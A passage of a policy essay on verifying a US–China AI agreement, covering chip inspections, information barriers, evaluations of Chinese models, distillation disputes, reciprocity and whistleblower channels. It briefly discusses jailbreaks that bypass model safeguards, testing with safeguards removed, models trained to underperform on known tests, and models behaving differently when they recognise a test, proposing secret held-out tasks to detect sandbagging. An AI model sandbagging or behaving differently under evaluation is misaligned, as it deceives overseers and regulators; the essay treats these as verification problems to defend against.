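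Inspectors could verify more during a visit if the operator had agreed to wire the chips so that they were unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. They would still need cameras or seals to make sure nobody rewired the building after they left, and the operator would have to give up large training runs at that site.

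### Instruments that hide what they measure

To check what the chips were doing, inspectors need instruments that handle secret information. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check whether a container holds a warhead, because the radiation that identifies the warhead also reveals something about its design. An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. American and Soviet scientists first demonstrated one in their Joint Verification Experiment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero*.

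Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, describe a simple design:

1. The host measures the radiation from one of its warheads in private, sorts it into 12 energy ranges, and punches the 12 totals into a card.
2. The device reads the card and displays a hash of it, so that the host cannot swap the card later without the inspectors noticing.
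3. The inspectors choose a genuine warhead, perhaps straight from a missile, to confirm that the card is right.
4. The device measures each further warhead for two or three minutes, compares the new totals with the card, and displays "pass" or "fail".

To compare the totals, the device calculates χ² = Σ(N − T)²/T, where T is a total on the card and N is the new total for the same energy range. If the card lists 10,000 for one range and the device counts 10,200, that range adds 200²/10,000, or 4. The warhead fails if the sum over all 12 ranges exceeds 30. A genuine warhead would fail by chance about once in 1,000 measurements. Glaser and colleagues tested the method on a ball of plutonium, which passed easily all 100 times.

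Getting both sides to trust the device is still an unsolved problem. Tolk (2007), of Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes between authentication, which assures the inspectors that the device works as specified, and certification, which assures the host that it gives no secrets away. The two conflict because, once the device has measured a warhead, the host does not want the inspectors to take the device away, in case it still contains the secret. But if it stays with the host, the inspectors cannot be sure that nobody has altered it. According to Glaser and colleagues, nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier as of 2020. The United States once certified one for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to check it themselves.

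Glaser and colleagues chose punched cards and a processor from the 1970s because they are simple enough to examine closely. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret and the inspectors supply its program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another approach, in which the equipment never measures the secret, so no secret data needs to be hidden.

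An old processor that can compare 12 numbers cannot rerun a frontier model, so the scheme for AI data centres has each state bring its own computer into a sealed room. A simple barrier would better suit other AI checks, such as the sensor that detects training from the current a chip draws. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attackers can use measurements of power and timing against the protected areas of chips, so raw readings from the sensor might reveal more than whether the chip was training. Inspectors would learn much less if they saw only "permitted" or "unfamiliar", though the host would still have to make sure that the sensor was not recording or transmitting the rest. Cankaya and colleagues take a similar precaution by controlling the timing of both the ordinary traffic and the hashes that their network gateway sends to the inspectors.

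### Would Chinese inspectors carry away the American lead?

The American lead in AI depends on chips, weights, training methods and skilled people. The Chinese inspectors in the imagined Virginia visit would leave with none of these. They would leave with a confirmed count of chips, which has some value to Beijing, but the United States would already have declared that number. The visit therefore does not support the objection that admitting any Chinese inspectors would give away the lead.

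The objection is stronger against more ambitious agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, and it lists the loss of the American lead as a separate drawback. The treaty would shrink that lead even if inspectors learned nothing, because it would forbid the large training runs that sustain the lead.

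Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that cooperation on safety could help a rival more than the leader, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to put a back door into jointly built equipment. They still find research on verification methods to be among the areas best suited to cooperation. Joint research exposes less than an inspection because the partners can choose what to share.

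The opposite argument is that AI companies are already so exposed to hackers that a controlled visit would reveal little more. There was good evidence of this exposure in September 2024. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. Harack and colleagues also accept the general logic that an inspection gives away no further secrets if spies would already have learned everything it might reveal by accident.

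But a company that is vulnerable to hackers may still have secrets they haven't stolen. A visit can also expose things that are hard to learn through a network, such as how guards behave or which employees seem unhappy, and these could make a later theft easier. The argument will also weaken as companies improve their security, while an inspection agreement might last for decades. It is most convincing for the chip count and the building's layout, which a capable intelligence service may already know, but it is a poor reason to allow unfamiliar devices or months of access. Companies that are still easy to break into should fix that before the inspectors come, and preparing for a visit could help them do it, as it did at Magna.

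### China's fear of a target list

Chinese officials have a different reason to worry. What American inspectors see could help the US government choose targets for sanctions or even attack.

The more immediate danger is sanctions. In a data centre in Guizhou, inspectors could read the serial numbers on smuggled Nvidia chips and perhaps trace the dealer who sold them. Labels on Chinese-made equipment could show which foreign suppliers Huawei still depended on. Allowing checks does not protect Chinese industry from other penalties, as the blacklistings of December 2022 showed.

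The fear that inspections could help an attacker is more plausible after Iraq. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UNSCOM because he feared that foreign powers would use what it learned to attack his regime, and the 1999 reports suggest that he was at least partly right. China observed the affair closely as a permanent member of the Security Council. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist any system that reveals where all their chips are, and point out that the locations would help someone plan a cyberattack even in peacetime.

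Inspectors visiting a large data centre in Guizhou would learn details of the inside, such as which equipment the site could not run without. Its location would already be known, because satellites can find a data centre of that size. Hosts could keep visitors out of the power and cooling rooms and let them read only the total supply. For smaller or military sites, Harack and colleagues suggest devices that would monitor chips closely while making it impossible to work out the chips' exact location.

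Preventing inspections from leading to sanctions is harder. The hosts could cover serial numbers and suppliers' names, and the treaty could forbid inspectors to record them, but inspectors would still remember anything they saw. Beijing might therefore insist that inspectors count chips without noting who made them. Washington would probably object, because it could not then use the inspections to find smuggled chips.

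## How much access to each other's models could the two states allow?

If the two states promised not to release a model that could break into computers on its own, someone would have to test how well each new model could do this. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test, ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and its score depends on how powerful an attack it builds. A rival state could learn the score by reading what the developer publishes, by running the test itself on a copy of the model, or through several intermediate levels of access.

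### From published scores to the weights

Published test results don't expose anything the developer wants to keep secret, but they cover only what it chose to measure. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and described its programming ability as roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran its own programming test and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for cyberattacks or resistance to misuse.

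If the two states shared test methods, a score would mean the same thing in both countries, and neither would have to show the other a model. But developers could train their models on the questions, which would make the scores worthless. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involve sensitive national security information. Still, they cite a precedent for sharing from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

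A rival state's testers could ask a model their own questions through a supervised connection, while the company watched and limited what they asked. They would learn how the model behaves for its customers, including on subjects the company would rather not test. The testing would reveal the testers' questions to the company and the model's answers to the testers, and another developer could use those answers as training material.

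A model that refuses to build a cyberattack may lack the ability, or its safeguards may be stopping it. To find out which, testers need a version with the safeguards removed. Some safeguards are filters that block certain questions and answers, and others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. CAISI measured the abilities of three American models with the filters off and the trained refusals still in place. During a test, Chinese testers with the same access would have a better tool for attacking American software than any customer can buy. They would also take home records of the attacks it had built.

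Testers who hold the weights can do all this without limit. They can also retrain a copy to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal, without the developer seeing their work. But the developer gives up the model itself unless the testers have to work in a sealed room like the one proposed for data centres. Even with the weights, testers can't tell what stronger models a developer is keeping back. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so no result can fully prove how a model will behave in use.

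### American tests of Chinese models

The United States already has the weights of many of China's best models, because their developers publish them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that most Chinese labs do this. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results, and CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025. To evaluate Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They didn't use Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai didn't see the questions.

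The table gives the main findings on ability from five of these evaluations. Four are NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and the GLM-5.2 report. The fifth is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the British government's AI Security Institute. The Kimi K3 scores come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

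| Chinese model | Date of evaluation | Ability compared with American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind |
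| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall, similar to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% in cyber tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models |

CAISI also tested how easily someone could misuse the models. When it used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model of 2025 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to work on the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

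### Objections to the tests

The 2025 evaluation came with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data. That is a fair complaint about how officials presented the results, but it doesn't refute the results themselves. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Beijing would reject that measure as part of a shared test, just as Washington would reject China's test questions on socialist values.

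The technical objections are more serious. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's score for DeepSeek on a standard programming test was far from results others accepted. They blamed a weak harness, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out a task, and think the harness affects such scores as much as the model does.

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) criticised how CAISI calculated the overall score in its next DeepSeek evaluation, of DeepSeek V4. CAISI combines its tests into a single scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, enough to raise an even chance to 91 per cent. According to Brand and Lambert, three of the nine tests had a huge effect on V4's place on this scale. CAISI had run one of the three only in part and estimated the rest, and another was private, so outsiders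 could not repeat it. On a similar index from Epoch AI, open models trail closed ones by three to seven months. Lambert believes the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to make sure it was running the model properly. It also disclosed that its mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. If a treaty set a limit at a particular score, a difference that small could decide whether a model broke it. Developers now complain when testers make their models look weak, but under a treaty that restricted dangerous abilities they would welcome a test setup that understated what their models could do.

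### Why China cannot do the same

Chinese testers can download some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, but the strongest American models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer theirs in China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the limits on access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with organisations that wanted to protect their systems, a group that grew to 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable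 5, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

The United States can therefore check a claim about GLM-5.2 at any time, while China has to rely on what an American company or CAISI says about Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep this arrangement. They want the talks to cover testing protocols and similar techniques but not access to American models, an idea the analyst Paul Triolo has called "politically radioactive". They also advise Washington not to press China to give up open models.

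Beijing may narrow the gap by closing some of its own models. In July 2026, officials discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In a speech that month, Xi called for more open source, but also for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

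On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not their use through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that, within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Beijing therefore seems to want a say over each release rather than an end to open models.

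If China started withholding weights, CAISI would have to send its questions to the Chinese developer's servers, where the developer could read them. Washington has no reason to negotiate over access while the models are free to download, but it would have one then.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models, for example to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run. American companies forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

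In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They got round the American companies' regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

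China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded on 9 September. She told reporters that she had not read the reports, but asked Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, a general denial that didn't address the details. The American document contains an error that is careless in so serious a charge, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September that year.

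The dispute over distillation makes Washington wary of supervised questioning because a test produces the well-chosen questions and frontier-model answers that a distiller wants. But the quantity need not be alarming, since a test of 5,000 questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each yields 10 million tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of the billions that, by the American account, Chinese companies have already taken.

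The content of the answers matters more. Fable 5's safeguards block sensitive questions about cyberattacks, which may help explain why Kimi K3 did so badly in the cyber tests even if Moonshot had trained it on Fable's answers. A test with the safeguards off would give the testers the material that the public version withholds. The company could at least hide the model's written reasoning, which the agencies say distillers try to extract, but the testers would then lose some of their best evidence of why the model acted as it did.

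Chinese testers would have their own reason to distrust the answers they received. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A tester who sent thousands of difficult questions from Beijing would look much like a distiller, and could not easily tell whether the company had altered the answers. For any supervised connection, the company would need to promise to switch off such countermeasures, and the testers would need some way to check that it had.

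### Tests with people from both countries

CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with a British partner, and the network of government AI safety institutes was founded in November 2024 without China. American and Chinese researchers cooperate much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues note that scientists from the two countries work together on AI more than those of any other pair of countries, and that some of this work is on safety.

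People from both countries have taken part in the same test at least once. In late 2024, Singapore's government and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for cultural bias in several models, among them Anthropic's and Meta's. Bias is much easier to test jointly than weapons capabilities, because neither state would mind a rival reading the answers. The exercise suggests that a third country can host a joint test, but not that either government would allow one for dangerous capabilities.

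Two Chinese scholars have called for more cooperation. AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating and red-teaming models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposes "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks. Parallel exercises would be easier to arrange, since each country would work only with its own models.

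### A test that each side runs at home

The two states could go one step further and have a third party check those parallel tests. It might work like this for an agreement on models that can carry out cyberattacks:

1. The two states agree on 500 tasks, and on the harness, the settings and the amount of computing a model may use on each.
2. The third party writes another 100 tasks of the same kind and keeps them secret until the day of the test.
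3. Each developer first runs the test on an open-weight model whose score both sides already know, to show that its equipment works properly.
4. It then tests its own model with the filters off, in its own building, while the third party's staff watch and read the results.
5. The third party tells both governments the score, to the nearest 10 points, and whether the developer followed the rules.

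The 100 secret tasks are there to catch a developer that has trained its model to fail the 500 it knew about. Suppose the model solves 30 per cent of the known tasks. Chance alone would produce a difference between the two scores of up to about 10 percentage points, 19 times out of 20 (1.96 × √(0.21/500 + 0.21/100) ≈ 0.098). The developer would therefore need to explain a score of 50 per cent on the secret tasks, but a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

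A developer could cheat more thoroughly by training the model to do badly at every task of this kind, so that both scores were low. The third party could look for this by comparing the result with the model's other abilities. CAISI's report gives scores on ExploitBench and on a difficult programming test for four models (Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), and the models rank in the same order on both. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a model that was excellent at programming and could not exploit a simple flaw would warrant further investigation. The third party could also have a few days to try better prompts and tools, since a developer hoping for a low score won't try very hard to find them.

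Neither government would have direct access to the other's model, which removes most of the worry about distillation. The third party's staff would see how the attacks worked, though, so they would have to leave their notes in the building. American companies already give outsiders considerable access, as Anthropic has with METR's staff, but those outsiders were not going to report results to Beijing, even rounded ones. The developer would also record a hash of the tested weights so that inspectors could later check that the model in use was the one tested. None of these measures would reveal a stronger, undeclared model.

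China would gain more at first, because it would get its first verified figure for a closed American model. The United States can already test most Chinese models after their release, so it would want the exchange to include unreleased ones. China would probably ask for the same from American companies, and they would find it harder to accept.

A trial could avoid all these difficulties by using only open-weight models. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run the agreed test on GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, then compare scores. If their scores for the same model differed by 20 points, the test would need more work before anyone relied on it for a model that the other side could not download.

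## Do an open and a closed political system make equal checks unequal?

The United States can see more of China's AI models than China can see of America's, because Chinese developers publish so many weights. But China can usually see more of what American companies and the American government are doing than the United States can see of their Chinese counterparts. Suppose each state may inspect ten of the other's data centres a year, and both secretly break the agreement. A journalist, a lawsuit, a company filing, a senator or an unhappy engineer might expose the American violation before an inspector did. In China, an inspector might be the only person both able and willing to report a violation. China would therefore end up knowing more, even with equal inspection rights.

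Americans made the same argument about the Soviet Union. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote that Moscow could learn what it needed just by following the American media, public debate and congressional hearings. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter by Allan Krass of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also contrasts a glut of American military information with the near absence of open Soviet sources. Krass added that much of the American material was inaccurate, speculative or politically inspired.

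The table uses invented numbers to make the argument more exact. Let i be the chance that inspectors find a violation within a year, and p the chance that someone else reveals it. If the two are independent, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − i)(1 − p). The table assumes p is 50 per cent in the United States and 20 per cent in China.

| Chance that inspectors find the violation | Total chance of discovery in the United States | Total chance of discovery in China |
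|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 70% | 52% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% |

To raise the overall chance of detection in China to 70 per cent, inspectors would need a 62.5 per cent chance of finding the violation themselves, instead of 40 per cent. Washington would therefore want longer visits or freer interviews in China than it allowed at home, and Beijing would call that unequal treatment. But the gap between the two countries' chances of detection shrinks from 30 points to three as inspections improve, so the difference between the political systems matters most when inspections are weak.

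Beijing could also make the opposite argument, that equal inspections disadvantage China. In the middle row, inspections add 20 points to the chance of discovery in the United States and 32 in China, so China gives up more secrecy for the same number of visits. President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955, which Moscow refused, would have had a similar effect by letting the United States and the Soviet Union freely photograph each other's territory from the air. According to SIPRI, the American air force already had the weapons for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces but lacked good information about its targets, which the flights would have supplied.

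### What people in China may tell a foreigner

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires every company and citizen to guard state secrets. Officials can classify information if its leak might harm the country's security and interests. The categories include science and technology, economic development, and anything else the national secrecy authority decides to add.

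The 2024 revision extended some precautions to "work secrets", unclassified information whose leak would have an "adverse impact", according to NBC Chicago. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School called this the most problematic article, because departments might apply the label too eagerly. Even before China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023, its courts could also punish people for passing on documents not marked secret, if they knew or should have known that the contents concerned national security, according to A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law*.

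Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that the revisions to the secrecy law mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. It advises multinational companies that deal with these organizations to consider the Data Security Law as well. That 2021 law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

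None of this would stop Beijing from admitting inspectors, but it would affect what staff dared to tell them. If inspectors asked an engineer in Guizhou how many chips her team used, she could not be sure whether the answer was secret. Beijing could remove that doubt with a regulation listing the questions staff must answer, because the secrecy law allows disclosures that other laws or administrative regulations require.

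Chinese AI companies would find it hard to defy an official order to keep quiet. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for keeping China behind in AI, describes Chinese labs as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control". It also reports that the armed forces use DeepSeek's models. Anthropic competes with these labs, but other evidence also points to the state's power over them. Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

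The Chinese government does not know everything its companies do, though, so a declaration it made in good faith could still be wrong. InternetUA also cites a report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Claude.

### What outsiders learn anyway

Much of Anthropic's evidence about Chinese labs comes from China. Executives there admitted they were short of chips, and an article in a state-owned outlet called distillation of American models the "back door" on which Chinese labs depended. China's foreign ministry has since rejected American accusations about distillation.

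Tenders can reveal what the state itself is doing. In 2021 researchers at CSET used several hundred published contracts to work out what kinds of AI the Chinese armed forces were buying. Job advertisements can also show where a project is located and what equipment its engineers will use. But Beijing can block access to such sources. In 2023 it restricted foreign access to several Chinese databases, and the Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' use of them was one reason.

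Scientific papers are another source. The IAEA routinely collects and analyses them for its safeguards work, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes monitoring AI research in the same way. This would work mainly against people who made little effort to hide. A government with a secret project would tell its researchers to stop publishing, though their silence might be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

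American intelligence did fairly well against Soviet secrecy. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, said that the United States had managed to "penetrate the screen of secrecy" around Soviet weapons, and SIPRI concluded that people exaggerated the problem of a closed society. But Dewey notes that the Soviet Union had been building a large illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk for about 18 months when American intelligence found it. AI research would be harder to find than a radar, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that a satellite could see.

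A closed state can also choose to show more. Late in the negotiations for SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet delegation handed over official figures for its bombers and missile launchers. According to SIPRI, the delegation's leader remarked that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". Kokeyev and Androsov's *Verification*, a study by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, describes a larger change after 1985. Within a few years, American inspectors were living beside the missile plant at Votkinsk.

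### What stays hidden in the United States

Even in the open American system, secret activity can take years to become public. Technicians hid antennas in the UN's equipment in Iraq in 1996, but the Washington Post did not expose this until 1999. At the recent pace of progress, a frontier model would become cheap to reproduce in three years.

Journalists have the most trouble reporting on classified work, and a government would probably classify a project that broke a treaty. An American intelligence employee can take a complaint to an inspector general or, through official channels, to the intelligence committees of Congress. But giving classified information to a Chinese inspector without permission would be a serious crime.

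Companies have also tried to silence their staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them. The episode supports both sides of the argument, since the company did suppress criticism but the press found out.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union applies its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But SB 53 does not protect people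 who report to foreign inspectors, and the federal Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. Beijing would have to rely on American whistleblowers going to American officials or reporters, and on the story then becoming public.

The argument about open societies is therefore fairly strong for a commercial lab with hundreds of employees, but much weaker for a small classified project, which could be almost as hard to discover in the United States as in China.

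### Open technology and open government

Chinese developers often publish technical details that American ones keep secret. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V3 model reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a plausible speed, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

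The figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments and cannot show whether it trained another model in secret. Outsiders also cannot learn from a technical paper what officials have told a company to hide. China can be open about technology while its government's conduct remains hard to check. The United States is often less open about technology, but its government's conduct is easier to check.

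Chinese openness is also uneven. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results.

### Three meanings of reciprocity

Both governments could demand reciprocity and mean different things by it.

| Meaning | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Each side makes ten visits a year under the same rules | One side may still know less |
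| Equal information | More visits in China and more model testing in the United States, until each side knows about as much | Nobody can measure this knowledge precisely |
| Different obligations of equal value | China admits more inspectors in return for verified test results from closed American models | Each side will tend to overvalue its own concession |

Equal rights are the easiest to write down and defend in public, as with the 30 inspectors that each superpower could post at the other's missile plant, but they can have unequal effects. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush proposed that parties to a chemical weapons treaty open all their "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" at short notice. The state owned almost all Soviet factories, while private companies owned much of the American arms industry, so the rule would have opened far more of the Soviet economy.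 Moscow quickly condemned it. In an AI treaty, the United States and China could easily quarrel over whether a private Chinese lab was "government-controlled".

Giving both countries equal information would benefit the United States but also expose it to Chinese demands. If American officials wanted extra access to Chinese sites because China has no free press, Chinese officials could ask for extra access to American models because their developers do not publish the weights.

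The United States and the Soviet Union considered trading different obligations during the SALT II talks. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union reportedly offered to limit its encryption of missile-test data if the United States accepted a total ban on cruise missiles. The United States did not accept the ban. A similar exchange over AI might be easier if each side offered information instead of giving up a weapon.

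Neither government has published a position on which kind of reciprocity it wants for AI. In arms control, the United States has usually pressed for more intrusive checks than its rival. In the negotiating record that SIPRI describes, 20 of 22 American proposals included such checks, compared with six of nine Soviet ones. This was partly because Soviet leaders had to satisfy only a few people near the top, while an American president needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and opponents could take their doubts to the press. The same domestic pressures would push a president towards equal information, at least where that meant learning more about China.

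The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong favours something closer to equal rights. According to AI Safety in China, Cai wants cooperation to be reciprocal and confined to a limited set of high-risk issues, and warns against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI or scientific exchange. But Beijing's older argument that transparency harms the weaker side more would justify requiring the stronger side to reveal more.

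Equal inspection rights are probably the best starting point, because neither government would have to explain at home why it had accepted worse terms than the other. Equal rights would satisfy Washington only if inspections could find most violations without help from the press. The two states could then trade additional access in the areas where each most lacked information.

### A whistleblower channel that could work in China

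Scher and Thiergart think that states could set up whistleblower programmes, with guarantees such as asylum, in less than a year. That looks optimistic for China. Since 15 September 2026, the government has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. Bloomberg reported in September that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to iNews24's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* (2026). Asylum abroad is of little use to engineers if they or their children cannot leave the country.

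Ordinary encrypted messages would not be safe enough either, because the state might be filming the sender or have tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues propose a routine that would make a whistleblower harder to identify:

1. The company regularly sends its relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured.
2. Every visit lasts equally long, so that nobody attracts attention by staying late.
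3. Employees read the declarations about their own work on a computer. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen.
4. Employees can speak to the inspectors privately about possible violations, within agreed limits, but may not hand over models, data or code.

Inspectors could compare the list of visitors with scientific papers and social media to see whether the company had left anyone out. They could also offer a reward for information, paid only after they had confirmed it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines their information helps to secure.

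In China, the channel would also need a published exemption from the secrecy and counter-espionage laws, and the Party leadership would have to endorse it openly. Families would need travel permission in advance, because a request made after a report would identify the whistleblower. American staff should have to make the same visits, and Congress would need to protect them too.

The two states could test the whistleblower channel by having each company put a few false entries in its declarations and give the inspectors a sealed list of them. If no employee reported any, the inspectors would know that the channel was not working. Employees who reported a real violation could also claim they had thought it was part of the test.

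Fear would make a report much less likely. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If each person in a project of that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 25 per cent.

A smaller team would have much the same effect. With only 30 people, the chance that at least one would report is 26 per cent, even if each were as willing to report as in the first case. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would leave inspectors relying more on the people who build, guard and repair the data centres.

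## Who would inspect, and how sure must each side be?

An engineer in Guizhou who wanted to report a secret training run might have to tell an American official, an employee of an international agency or a Swiss scientist. The difference would matter to her and to both governments. The table compares four kinds of inspectorate.

| Who inspects | Access | Trust in the findings | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
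| Each state inspects the other | Whatever each will grant in order to get the same | High in the inspecting state, low elsewhere | Highest, because inspectors report to a rival government |
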